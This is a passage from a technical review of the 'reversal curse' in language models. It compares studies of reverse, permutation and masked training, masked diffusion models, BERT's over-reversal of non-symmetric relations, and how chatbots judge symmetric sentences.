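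An error in the worked examples adds to the doubt about whether the model understands the relation. For the question "A is whose child?", the template printed in the paper's appendix restates the fact as "A's child is B", which is false. The model trained on "A's father is B" still improved on this question, from 94.0% to 96.6%. If Guo and colleagues used the printed template, the false statement did not lower accuracy, which would be expected if the model only needed the right name.

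Using real people has a drawback here too, though a different one from the GPT-4 test. Llama's original training data probably covered many of these families. Any sentences in it that put the parent first would have helped the celebrity-first models on reverse queries, so exposure to them cannot explain those models' failure. But the other two models seem to have become worse at naming parents. Berglund and colleagues had found the original Llama models much better at naming parents than children, yet after fine-tuning on "B's child is A", the model named a given celebrity's parent about 1% of the time. It could very likely name more of them before fine-tuning. After only 30 passes over sentences that end in a celebrity's name, a model may simply answer with celebrities' names, as the fine-tuned Gemini did with the invented people. This tendency may explain part of the near-zero accuracy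 in the lower half of the table.

The contrast between the two changes is too large for the habit to reverse, and it appears in all four models. Guo and colleagues also drew on it for the remedy they then tested, which rearranges the phrases of the training sentences without changing the relation words.

### Newer models

There does not seem to be a published re-test of the celebrity pairs on models from 2025 or 2026, with or without reasoning or web search. Asking a current model about Mary Lee Pfeiffer is no substitute, because its training data may include Berglund and colleagues' paper and the many discussions of it, which put her name next to her son's in both orders. An online course exercise, Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, tells students that newer models will probably get the question right, and hints that they should consider when the study came out. A model with web search could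 also find a page about her and read the answer there.

The closest thing to a re-test, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), uses different facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on them without search. Each fact links two things mentioned in a passage. A direct question names the one mentioned first and asks for the other, as in "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The reverse question asks which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues discarded a fact if any of its questions had more than one answer. This solves the problem of siblings, but it probably also removes many questions about a parent's child.

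They gave each model eight attempts per question and required more than half of the gradable answers to be right, a much stricter rule than one success in ten. They also looked only at facts the model had stored, which they tested by giving it the original passage up to the missing answer. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions.

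GPT-5's nine-point gap is not comparable with GPT-4's larger one, because the facts are different and many Wikipedia facts probably appear in the training data in both orders. GPT-5's 74% may therefore include many facts that it never had to reverse. The test for stored facts also uses the passage's own order, so it selects for forward recall, as Berglund and colleagues' list did. This selection matters little for GPT-5, because nearly all the facts passed.

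Reasoning improved GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which reduced the gap to about two points. LLaMA-7B's result was quite different, but GPT-5 is a far stronger model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, and it was not following a one-step template. Calderon and colleagues believe that reasoning mainly helps a model find a fact it has stored. As evidence, they report that in models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the model could not otherwise recall, but at most 20% of the facts it had not stored. A forward search through Manchester bands, like the Gemini model's search for the free-diver, would produce the same pattern because it also depends on the fact being stored.

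The multiple-choice results are open to a similar doubt. When the models were given four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can start there and recall the association in the forward direction, as Lin and colleagues' models could with names.

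Calderon and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from unpopular ones. Without reasoning, however, it could answer all the direct and reverse questions for 84.6% of the stored facts from popular pages and only 63.3% of those from unpopular ones. Most parents of film stars are less well known than anyone with a page of their own. GPT-4 may therefore have had difficulty with their names partly because they rarely appeared in its training data, in either order.

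## Training on reversed text and on masked text

Guo and colleagues traced the failures on celebrities and their parents to the order of the names, which suggests training the model on the missing order. Researchers have tried this by rearranging the words of the training sentences, by having a language model write out the reversed facts, and by hiding parts of each sentence for the model to fill in. All three methods can raise scores on reverse queries, but they differ in how much of the answer the training already supplies.

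### What each method writes

Applied to an identity statement, a symmetric fact and one half of an inverse pair, the methods produce the following text:

| Method | Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | Alice Reed is married to Bob Hale | Alice Reed is the parent of Bob Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two ends | The director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington | Bob Hale is married to Alice Reed | Bob Hale is the parent of Alice Reed (false) |
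| Write out the reversed fact | The director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington | Bob Hale is married to Alice Reed | Bob Hale is the child of Alice Reed |
| Reverse every word | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne | Hale Bob to married is Reed Alice | Hale Bob of parent the is Reed Alice |
| Reverse the words but keep names whole | "A Journey Through Time" of director the is Daphne Barrington | Bob Hale to married is Alice Reed | Bob Hale of parent the is Alice Reed |
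| Reverse whole phrases | the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington | Bob Hale is married to Alice Reed | Bob Hale is the parent of Alice Reed (labelled as reversed) |
| Hide the first name | ____ is the director of "A Journey Through Time" | ____ is married to Bob Hale | ____ is the parent of Bob Hale |

Swapping the names is enough to reverse "married to", but for "parent of", only the method that writes out the reversed fact gives a correct inverse.

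Golovneva and colleagues propose reverse training, in which the model reads every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. "Alice Reed is the parent of Bob Hale" becomes "Bob Hale of parent the is Alice Reed", which is the same sentence read from right to left and does not claim that Bob is the parent. They compare reversed text to a second language, which the model can recognise by its syntax. Syntax is not always enough, since "Alice admires Bob" becomes "Bob admires Alice", a normal sentence that may be false, but there are usually other clues, such as a full stop at the beginning.

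In Guo and colleagues' permutation training, a second language model, Vicuna-13B, divides each sentence into names and phrases. The model being trained then receives these in their original order, reversed or shuffled, with equal probability, and tags mark the reversed and shuffled versions. If Vicuna treats "is the parent of" as one phrase, "A is the parent of B" becomes "B is the parent of A", which is false, and only the tag distinguishes it from an ordinary statement. This is less of a risk with the sentences Guo and colleagues used, because "A's father is B" becomes the true sentence "B is A's father" if "A's father" stays together.

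### Results for descriptions

Both groups tested their methods on the fictitious people and their descriptions. Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared within the first 64 tokens. Its accuracy on reverse queries, in percent, was:

| Fine-tuning text | Name, given the description | Description, given the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 4.0 |
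| Ordinary, plus word reversal with names whole | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary, plus reversal of random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0 | 70.0 |

The difference between the columns comes from what the reversed text keeps intact. When names stay whole, the model learns to produce "Daphne Barrington" after the description. For someone whose description came first in the original training text, it learns to produce the description after the name, but with most of the words in reverse order, which doesn't help when the answer must be in normal English. Reversing the order of random segments keeps longer stretches of text in their original order. In a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter model, segments of up to 5 tokens gave 52.3% for names and 10.7% for descriptions, compared with 96.3% and 70.7% for segments of up to 25 tokens.

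Permutation training did better still. With it, Guo and colleagues' LLaMA-7B named the right person for every description, up from none after ordinary fine-tuning. They scored the model's own descriptions with BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording, and the reverse score rose from 19.65 to 83.85, about the same as in the trained order. Lv and colleagues had earlier modified LLaMA's attention so that it could use later words during fine-tuning. Their model got 68% of names right, but its descriptions hardly improved.

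These results are mostly about recall. Text reversed by phrase can contain the statement that the test withholds, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington". Text reversed by word does not contain that statement in normal English, but it trains the model to produce the name after the description. The model then only has to apply that link in forward text, and an identity statement has no second relation word to work out.

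One of Golovneva and colleagues' control runs supports this reading. They fine-tuned a model on facts about the fictitious people in the ordinary word order only, after pre-training it on a trillion tokens of text in both directions. Its reverse accuracy was 0.0% for names and 0.3% for descriptions, so pre-training on reversed text had not enabled it to reverse new facts. When they also included reversed fine-tuning sentences with names kept intact, the same model reached 78.3% for names.

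Training on reversed text can teach a model to recall a name only in the form that the reversed text presents. Golovneva and colleagues also used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's full name, and asked for the name given the other details. The model was trained on such questions about half of the people and tested on the other half. Ordinary training scored 0.0%, even though the model had seen examples in both directions for half of the people. Reversal that kept names whole scored 99.0% on full names when the question gave all six details, but 0.3% when the question asked only for the last name. Full word reversal scored 99.3% on last names and 0.0% on full names, because the last name comes first in its backward text.

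The training also didn't help with a question that gave only the birth date. Many of the 100,000 people probably share a birth date, which would lower accuracy but would not alone bring it to zero. According to Golovneva and colleagues, the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the details together and not from each one separately.

### Results for features and parents

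The cleanest test of reverse training on inverse relations uses invented symbols. Golovneva and colleagues paired 10,000 entities with 10,000 others and wrote each fact as "a12 a64 has a feature b54 b42". For half of the pairs, the training data also contained the inverse, "b54 b42 is a feature of a12 a64". They then tested the model on the inverse facts for the other half.

A small model trained from scratch in the ordinary way scored 0.0%, even with 5,000 examples given in both directions. Berglund and colleagues' experiment included 30 people described in both directions, which left open whether more examples would have been enough. For this small model and this inverse pair, 5,000 were not enough. Reverse training that kept the entities whole scored 100%. Full word reversal scored 95.8% for two-word entities but only 2.0% for five-word ones, since the model has to put the words of longer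 names back into the right order.

Here the model has something to infer, because it has seen the tested pair in backward text, as "b54 b42 feature a has a12 a64", but the question uses the new phrase "is a feature of". The other 5,000 pairs show how the phrases correspond. However, each entity has only one partner, so the model could also ignore the phrase and name the partner.

Permutation training on the celebrity pairs has the same ambiguity. With phrases rearranged, the model trained on "A's father is B" correctly answered about 95% of questions that gave the parent's name, up from less than 10%. It did so whether the question used "father" or "child", although "child" never occurred in its fine-tuning sentences. Reversing the tokens, which breaks up the names, never raised accuracy above 13%. Rearranging the phrases therefore trained the model on the names in the order the questions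 required, but a model that simply named the celebrity paired with a parent would do equally well.

Rearranging a training sentence cannot add information that the sentence lacks. After permutation training, the model trained on "B's child is A" answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 97.1% of the time, but it scored only 65.0% when asked specifically for the father or the mother. The training sentence does not give the parent's sex.

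Golovneva and colleagues also tested reverse training on a much larger scale, training 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch and asking them about real celebrities and their parents. Given ten attempts to name a parent's celebrity child, the best reverse-trained model succeeded 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same amount of computation. The ordinary model also scored 3.9% at naming a celebrity's parent, so at this size there was no gap between directions for reverse training to close. The gain was small, and the researchers did not hold any families out of the training text, which may have named some parents before their children even without reversal.

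Neither group tested a symmetric relation, but reversed text should work at least as well for "married to" as for "parent of", because the question in the other direction uses the same relation word.

### Reversals written by a language model

Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write out inferences. Their prompt showed that from "trillips are taller than zax" the model should infer that zax are shorter than trillips. This inference swaps the names and also changes "taller" to "shorter", so it remains true, whereas swapping only the names would make the sentence false.

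They applied this to 100 comparisons between invented creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test compared the probabilities of "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Both sentences have the names in the same order, so the model only has to give the one with "less" a higher probability, without retrieving "femp" from "glon". A model that swapped the names but kept the relation word would choose the wrong sentence. The test therefore isolates the relation word, which few tests do.

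Putting the training set in the prompt worked modestly better than ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with the written inferences added to the training set worked better still. The written inferences also helped with facts about invented categories, where "gruds are a type of abmes" becomes "abmes include gruds". For these facts, the model learned more when each sentence of a document was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a restated fact teaches the model little when it comes just after the original sentence, which already makes it easy to predict.

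As with the fictitious people, the written inferences can include the withheld statement. A competent writer who sees the prompt's example about height will write "glon are less dangerous than femp", which is the correct test answer word for word. The writer has made the inference, and the fine-tuned model only has to reproduce it.

The model that writes the reversals also has to distinguish relations that can be reversed from those that can't. It should turn "Alice is married to Bob" into "Bob is married to Alice", but it should not turn "Alice admires Bob" into "Bob admires Alice". Lampinen and colleagues instruct it to use only logic and language, but their examples include neither a symmetric relation nor one that has no valid reversal. If it wrote an invalid reversal, the fine-tuned model would learn a false statement.

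### Which parts the model must fill in

Masked training adds no new sentences to the training data. Lv and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model trained to fill in blanks might avoid the reversal curse. Coda-Forno and colleagues later examined which blanks matter, comparing ordinary next-token training with two alternatives. One is masked training as in BERT. The other gives an autoregressive model a sentence with a blank, followed by the complete sentence, and trains it only on the complete version. For "Alice Reed is the parent of Bob Hale", the model first reads "____ is the parent of Bob Hale" and then has to produce "Alice Reed". It still predicts from left to right, but it can now use the second name to predict the first.

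All their datasets include two-way examples, and the test asks for the reverse of facts trained in one direction. Ordinary training scored near zero. The other results, in percent, were:

| Data | Kind of reversal | Masked model | Autoregressive model with blanks | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | inverse pairs | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Invented creatures | inverse pairs | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
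| Fictitious people | identity statements | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The clearest result is in the last column. A model that never had to fill in the first name of the training sentence could not produce that name in answer to a reverse query, even though it had filled in the other parts of the sentence and both names were visible throughout. The autoregressive model always had some success on Simple Reversal when training hid the first name at least some of the time, but the masked model succeeded reliably only when training hid both names.

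The same failure appears in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B", masking A and the relation but never B, and then tested it on completing "A > ____". The model scored 0% even though the training sentences had the same order, so training with B only as context did not teach it to produce B.

The table does not show that identity statements are easier to reverse than inverse pairs, because the datasets differ in other ways. The fictitious people have ordinary names while the invented creatures have made-up ones, and the creature data contain only about 40 facts in both directions. The two methods are also hard to compare, because on both datasets the masked model is BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the autoregressive model is the much larger Gemma-3 4B.

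Simple Reversal offers the best evidence that a model made an inference. The data come from *Latent learning* (2025), which pairs relations such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". Each entity appears in facts about 20 different relations, so the model has to know which relation the question is about, whereas with the celebrities' parents it could answer by naming a single partner. The two-way examples show that "meeker than" is the inverse of "fiercer than", and masking the first name trains the model to predict it from the second, but the model has to combine the two itself. Ordinary training on the same two-way examples failed, so even if the model learned the rule, that was not enough without practice in predicting the first name.

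### Whether the two directions share one memory

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and retrieve it from either side, or store it separately for each direction. To look for signs of either, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the internal state of their trained models just before they answered, once for the forward query and once for the reverse, and measured how far apart the two states were. Averaged over 20 facts, the two states were far apart, and in the masked model they were about as far apart as the states for unrelated facts.

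Two distant states might still be connected by a consistent step, just as the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen" in some word representations. To check this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the reverse state from the forward state and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from those between a fact and some other fact. The classifier could not distinguish reversals from changes to an unrelated fact in the autoregressive model, while in the masked model it mainly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same first name.

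They conclude that the models probably store each direction as a separate entry. The evidence fits this conclusion but is not decisive. A forward query leads to B and a reverse query to A, so the states just before the answers would differ somewhat even if both queries used a shared memory. They acknowledge that a linear classifier would also miss a more complicated connection. Their two measurements also conflict on which model groups facts more strongly by the name that comes first. By distance, it is the autoregressive model, but they conclude from the classifier results that it is the masked model.

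### Masked diffusion and over-reversal

Separate entries are compatible with the one-layer model that Jeon and colleagues use to analyse masked diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in blanks. The one-layer model stores the link from Bob to Alice separately from the link from Alice to Bob. The forward sentence and the reverse query share the link from Bob to Alice, but masked training strengthens it only when Alice's name is hidden, which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' result.

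Jeon and colleagues also calculate how one small training step on the forward sentence affects the reverse query. If p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to the right name in the two cases, and p_C and q_C are those it gives to a wrong name C, the stored links' contribution to the overlap between the two gradients is

α_forward · α_reverse · [(1 − p)(1 − q) + Σ p_C q_C],

where each α is the attention paid to Bob and the sum runs over all wrong names. Every factor is positive, so a small enough adjustment of the links that improves the forward prediction also improves the reverse one.

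To see whether large models benefit, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three autoregressive ones on celebrities and their parents. Each model saw the facts in one direction only, with no two-way examples. The reverse query changed both the name order and the relation word, from "Alice's child is Bob" to "Bob's parent is ____". Reverse accuracy, in percent, was:

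| Model | Type | Trained parent first | Trained child first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | masked diffusion | 48.3 | 43.7 |
| Dream-7B | masked diffusion | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | autoregressive | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | autoregressive | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | autoregressive | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The diffusion models do much better, but still clearly worse than in the trained order, where LLaDA scored 76.7% and 87.7%. *DiffER* reports that a diffusion model collapsed on direct reversal, partly because random blanks can split a name and leave half of it visible, whereas Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference between directions in their diffusion model. Jeon and colleagues take Qwen-3.5's low scores as a sign that reasoning models do not automatically avoid the reversal curse, but they limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning.

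As with Guo and colleagues' models, LLaDA's fine-tuning data never included the reversed statement, but fine-tuning did train the link the question needs, whether from child to parent or from parent to child. LLaDA must have learned from its earlier training how "child" and "parent" are related, unless it answered without using the relation word, by giving whichever name was paired with Bob.

Ignoring the relation word is harmless only if the reversal is valid. The calculation for the one-layer model doesn't depend on the relation, so it applies equally to the query "Bob is the parent of ____". Training on "____ is the parent of Bob" strengthens the link from Bob to Alice, which makes Alice a more likely answer to that query too, although she is Bob's parent and not his child. In this model each word adds its own contribution to Alice's score, so the word "parent" can make her more or less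 likely in general but cannot change what the link from Bob contributes, except by changing how much attention Bob receives. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how a model learns what an inverse relation means, or when the reuse of stored links becomes harmful over-reversal.

An experiment on position by Jeon and colleagues illustrates the danger. They trained one-layer models on pairs of letters separated by meaningless filler, always in one order, and varied only how the models represented position. In sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position was part of each token's own representation, 43.1% with RoPE, the method common in current language models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance. The data contain no relation words, and every reversal counts as correct. On sentences such as "Alice admires Bob",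 near-perfect transfer would be a fault, because Bob may not admire Alice. Jeon and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scores as a ranking of the three methods.

Coda-Forno and colleagues checked for over-reversal, which Kassner and colleagues had found in BERT. They trained models on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then gave the successful ones "glon are more dangerous than ____". A model that had only linked the two names would answer "femp". None did, and the result was the same on Simple Reversal. These models had many layers, so the relation word could affect how they used a link, and their training data included other pairs with both relation words used correctly.

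## BERT and the problem of knowing which relations reverse

Coda-Forno and colleagues' successful models did not swap the names where the swap was invalid. In 2020, Kassner and colleagues trained BERT on symmetric relations and inverse pairs. Their model, by contrast, recalled facts in the reverse direction very accurately but reversed almost every relation, including those that do not reverse.

### Training on one rule at a time

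Kassner and colleagues wrote their training data in an artificial language whose 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes were all meaningless strings. Each sentence consisted of a subject, a relation and an object or attribute. For each of six logical rules, they made a separate corpus and trained BERT on it from scratch. Half of the relations in a corpus followed the rule, and the other half occurred only in random facts.

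Three of the rules separate the two changes that many reversal tests combine. The examples below are the English ones from the paper, and the last column gives BERT's precision on facts it had not seen:

| Rule | Example | Name order | Relation word | Test precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | "bird can fly" and "bird is able to fly" | kept | changed | 98.28% |
| Symmetry | "Barack married Michelle" and "Michelle married Barack" | reversed | same | 98.40% |
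| Inversion | "John loves soccer" and "soccer thrills John" | reversed | changed | 87.21% |

For the symmetry corpus, a program picked a relation r and drew 800 random pairs of entities. For each pair (e, f), it put "e r f" in one set of facts and "f r e" in another. BERT trained on all of the first set and a random 90% of the second, and was tested on the remaining 10%. It therefore saw about 90% of the pairs in both directions, and had to complete "f r ____" for pairs it had seen only as "e r f". The inversion corpus works the same way, except that the second set contains "f s e", where s is the inverse of r.

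The paper is inconsistent about how many relations followed the rule. The text implies 250, half of the 500, but the pseudocode samples 20. The appendix also refers to 20 and reports similar results with 50 and 100, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on the precision figures.

Changing the relation word or reversing the names barely lowered the score on its own, but doing both lowered it by 11 points. This may not mean that inverse pairs are harder than symmetric relations, because BERT had about half as many examples of each inverse relation word to learn from. A symmetric relation word occurs in both sets of facts, while each word of an inverse pair occurs in only one. The equivalence test is also easier in one respect, because the answer is one of 1,000 attributes rather than one of 5,000 entities. Kassner and colleagues give a single figure for each rule and don't report the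 variation between training runs.

All three scores are far above those from ordinary autoregressive training, such as the 0.0% that Golovneva and colleagues' small model scored on an inverse pair. This is probably partly because BERT's random masking sometimes hides the first entity of "e r f", which was necessary for masked training in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments.

BERT could not have scored so well without using the relation word, whereas the models in the celebrity experiments could have. The program drew pairs at random for each relation, so even if only 20 relations followed the rule, an average entity had about six partners in the symmetric facts alone. BERT needed the relation word to choose the right one.

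### Over-reversal

Kassner and colleagues also checked relations that did not follow the symmetry rule. They took random facts of the form "e r f" from the symmetry corpus and prompted BERT with "f r ____". BERT answered e in close to 100% of cases. It had learned which relation connected the two entities, but not that their order mattered.

BERT reached 98.40% without needing to work out which relations were symmetric, because it treated them all as symmetric. It may not have needed the two-way examples either. Jeon and colleagues' analysis suggests that masked training on "e r f" strengthens the link from f to e whatever the relation means, and the random relations had no two-way examples. Kassner and colleagues instead think that BERT generalised from the symmetric half of the corpus to the other half. Training BERT only on random facts would distinguish the two explanations.

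They also considered their own test unfair because BERT never saw evidence against symmetry. This is only partly true, since the symmetric relations appeared in both directions for nearly every pair and the random ones did not, so a careful observer could have told them apart. But training corrects a wrong answer only if the question occurs in the training data. If "f r ____" never comes up, the model can keep a strong tendency to answer e without being penalised.

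In the next experiment, Kassner and colleagues added a new set of relations with facts in linked pairs, "e r f" and "f r g", where g is always different from e. One such pair doesn't prove that a relation is non-symmetric, because if Anna is a friend of Tom and Tom is a friend of Ben, Tom may still be a friend of Anna. But hundreds of pairs in which no fact also appears in reverse are good evidence that the relation is not symmetric. BERT memorised the new training facts perfectly, but mostly as individual exceptions. It recognised only 14.85% of the held-out facts as non-symmetric and treated the other 85.15% as if the names could be swapped.

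### Wrong inverses

In the inversion corpus, BERT had to change the relation word as well as the order, and it made mistakes with both. Kassner and colleagues illustrate the corpus with capitals, although the real training data used meaningless strings. Suppose that the model has trained on "Paris CapitalOf France", and that other pairs have shown it that HasCapital is the inverse of CapitalOf. There are three new questions to ask about Paris and France:

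| Question | BERT's answer | Resulting statement | Change from the training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| France HasCapital ____ | Paris | true | order and word |
| Paris HasCapital ____ | France | false | word only |
| France CapitalOf ____ | Paris | false | order only |

The test includes only the first question, so a model that would get the other two wrong still receives full credit. We would expect all three answers from a model that has learned that this pair of relation words links Paris and France, but not which word goes with which order. Kassner and colleagues report that BERT made both kinds of wrong prediction but do not give a rate for either.

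They then added counter-evidence to this corpus, and test precision fell from 87.21% to 17%. The fall is hard to interpret because the counter-evidence conflicts with the test answers. For each pair of facts "f r e" and "e s f", they describe adding "f r g" and "e s h", with different entities in place of the original objects. In the capitals example, this would mean adding "Paris CapitalOf Spain" and "France HasCapital Rome". The correct completion of "France HasCapital ____" in the test is still Paris, but the model has now trained on a sentence that completes it with Rome.

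A model that had learned the inverse rule perfectly might still give the answer it had memorised. If the scoring had counted Rome as a second correct answer, a model that only remembered its training sentences would have scored about half, so the 17% suggests that only the withheld answer counted. The 17% could therefore mean either that BERT hadn't learned the rule or that it gave a memorised answer instead of an inferred one. The 14.85% for non-symmetric relations is better evidence, because in that test the experimenters withheld the competing answer g.

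Memorised answers may also explain why Coda-Forno and colleagues found no over-reversal. Their Simple Reversal data have about 20,000 facts before reversal, enough for one fact per entity under every relation. If the facts are spread evenly, nearly every swapped question already has an answer in the training data, and a model that swapped names freely would have been penalised constantly. In Kassner and colleagues' corpora, a relation has about 800 facts for 5,000 entities, so most swapped questions never appear in training. This difference does not obviously explain why the models also made no such errors on the much smaller data about invented creatures. Coda-Forno and colleagues' data also contained no symmetric relations to generalise from.

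### Over-reversal in other systems

BERT is not the only kind of model with this problem. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) describes it in PairRE, a method for representing knowledge graphs. PairRE gives each relation two vectors, r^H for the subject and r^T for the object, and scores a fact highly when h∘r^H ≈ t∘r^T, where h and t represent the two entities and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. If the swapped fact is also true, then t∘r^H ≈ h∘r^T. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling h∘t, where its entries are not zero, gives

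(r^H)² = (r^T)².

This condition does not involve the entities, so once training has made the relation's two vectors satisfy it, any fact with that relation becomes reversible, whether or not the data support it for that pair. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* found that the condition approximately held both for relations that were symmetric throughout the data and for relations that were symmetric only locally. For example, "brother of" reverses only between men, so a model could correctly learn that some "brother of" facts reverse but wrongly apply this to all of them.

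PairRE reverses too much within a single relation, while BERT carried reversal over from one relation to another. Kassner and colleagues suspect that people have the opposite tendency, though they did not test this. Most English verbs are not symmetric, so a person who learns a new one probably assumes that it doesn't reverse without evidence that it does. They also caution that their finding may not hold for much larger training sets, in which each relation occurs millions of times. They studied each rule in isolation, so their BERT never had to learn from a single corpus that some relations keep the same word when the names swap and others need a different one. Zhu and colleagues later compared symmetric and inverse relations in GPT-style models trained on statements about friends, spouses and fathers.

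### BERT and ordinary English

Kassner and colleagues also tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which had already been trained on large amounts of English text, and reported results for whichever model was more consistent on each relation. They counted a prediction as consistent if the model's answers in the two directions followed the rule, even if the answers were wrong.

| Relation | Kind | Consistent | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent |
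|---|---|---|---|---|
| "shares borders with" | symmetric | 152 | 152 | 2 |
| "is the opposite of" | symmetric | 179 | 170 | 71 |
| "is the capital of" / "'s capital is" | inverse pair | 59 | 59 | 1 |
| "smaller than" / "larger than" (countries) | inverse pair | 54 | 23 | 99 |
| "smaller than" / "larger than" (planets) | inverse pair | 9 | 9 | 36 |

Results differ more between individual relations than between the two kinds. The near-perfect results for borders and capitals probably come from memorization. Kassner and colleagues found 54,800 Google hits for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta", so both versions were probably in the training data.

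The models seem moderately successful on opposites, with about 72% of their predictions consistent. But they also completed "high is the same as ____" with "low", and "low is the same as ____" with "high". They had learned that the two words often occur together, and they used that association even when the sentence required a word with the same meaning.

The results for size are the most revealing because the sentence gave both names and the model only had to choose between "smaller" and "larger", so it did not need to recall a name. A model that chose at random would be consistent half the time. The models were consistent 35% of the time for countries and 20% for planets, so they usually chose the same word in both orders. For example, one predicted both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil. This is over-reversal in models trained on real text, and Kassner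 and colleagues suggest that such comparisons are rare in sources like Wikipedia.

Some measures of symmetry cannot detect this fault because they cover only relations that really are symmetric. Cao and colleagues describe one from a 2023 study by Mruthyunjaya and colleagues, in which a model is asked for Bart Simpson's sibling and then for Lisa's. The pair scores 1 if Lisa is among the model's top k answers to the first question and Bart is among its top k answers to the second, and 0 otherwise. BERT beat even GPT-3, a far larger autoregressive model, on this measure, but the score depends on knowing the fact as well as on reversing it.

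### Recognising symmetric statements

A fairer test includes both relations that reverse and relations that don't. In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) built such a test from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The work dates from December 2023, according to a footnote. The models are BERT-type encoders, the largest being RoBERTa-Large, so the results do not cover current chat models.

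Each of the 400,000 examples consists of a statement and a copy with the names swapped. If the relation is symmetric, the first entails the second. If it is antisymmetric, the first contradicts the second, because Yuan and Vlachos define an antisymmetric relation as one whose swapped statement must be false. For example, swapping the names in "Nibong LRT Station is part of LRT Singapore" would make the whole network part of one station. A second version of the data replaces the names with Wikidata's identification numbers so that the model can't use what it knows about the things named. The model always sees the original statement, so it has to recognize the relation's logic but doesn't have to recall any facts.

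Before training on the task, RoBERTa-Large scored 48.3% with names and 49.7% with numbers, where guessing gives 50%. A version already trained on a general entailment dataset scored 51.2% and 56.7%. Four smaller encoders did no better. The scores for the models without entailment training don't necessarily mean that those models lack information about symmetry. A plain encoder cannot output "entails" or "contradicts", so Yuan and Vlachos added a simple classifier that compared each example with its nearest neighbour, and this classifier may have missed the information.

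Training on the task changed the result completely. RoBERTa-Large reached 100% on both versions with every method they tried, after as few as 48 examples and at most 400. Ordinary fine-tuning needed 336. The most economical method borrows from *RotatE*. It represents the two sentences as vectors p and h and each label as a vector l, and chooses the label with the smallest distance

d = 1 − cos(h, p∘l).

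Unlike the usual cosine similarity between p and h, this distance can change when the two sentences are swapped. Performance on the general entailment dataset fell by between 5.8% and 21.5% after training, and by 11.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

There are only 14 relations, each with one fixed sentence template, so a model could score 100% by learning one label for each template. The 100% therefore doesn't show that the models learned what makes a relation symmetric. On average, 48 examples provide three or four for each relation. Five relations appear symmetric from their wording: "is a sibling of", "partially overlaps with", "is different from", "possibly the same as" and a relation between male and female versions of a name. The other nine include "is part of", "is located in" and "is the mother of".

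Excluding this explanation would require testing the model on relations it had not trained on. In the appendix, Yuan and Vlachos describe how they selected the 14 most popular relations, retrieved the facts, swapped the names and applied the templates, but they do not mention holding out any relation. Replacing the names with numbers shows that the models don't depend on particular entities, but not that they could judge a relation outside those 14. Yuan and Vlachos say that the problem is far from solved and that their sentences lack variety.

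The dataset also doesn't test inverse pairs. It includes "is a child of", "is the mother of" and "is the father of", but the second sentence always uses the same relation word as the first.

A later study, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), tried to identify the relation between two words from their vectors in several models, and found symmetric relations harder to detect than asymmetric ones. The best scores were between 0.20 and 0.30 for the four asymmetric relations, such as part and whole, but only 0.16 for antonyms and 0.12 for synonyms, which are symmetric. This is consistent with the over-reversal in BERT, which swapped names readily but did not separate symmetric relations from the rest.

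### Judgements by chat models

Chat models can simply answer a question about whether a statement reverses. Rim and Choi (2024), in *Empirical Study of Symmetrical Reasoning in Conversational Chatbots*, gave five chatbots 400 sentence pairs, covering 40 verbs in ten contexts each, and asked them to rate how similar the two versions were in meaning. The chatbots' ratings correlated with average human ratings as follows:

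| Chatbot (March 2024) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemini Advanced | 0.802 |
| HuggingChat | 0.717 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.640 |
| Perplexity with Llama 2 | 0.466 |
| Copilot | 0.441 |

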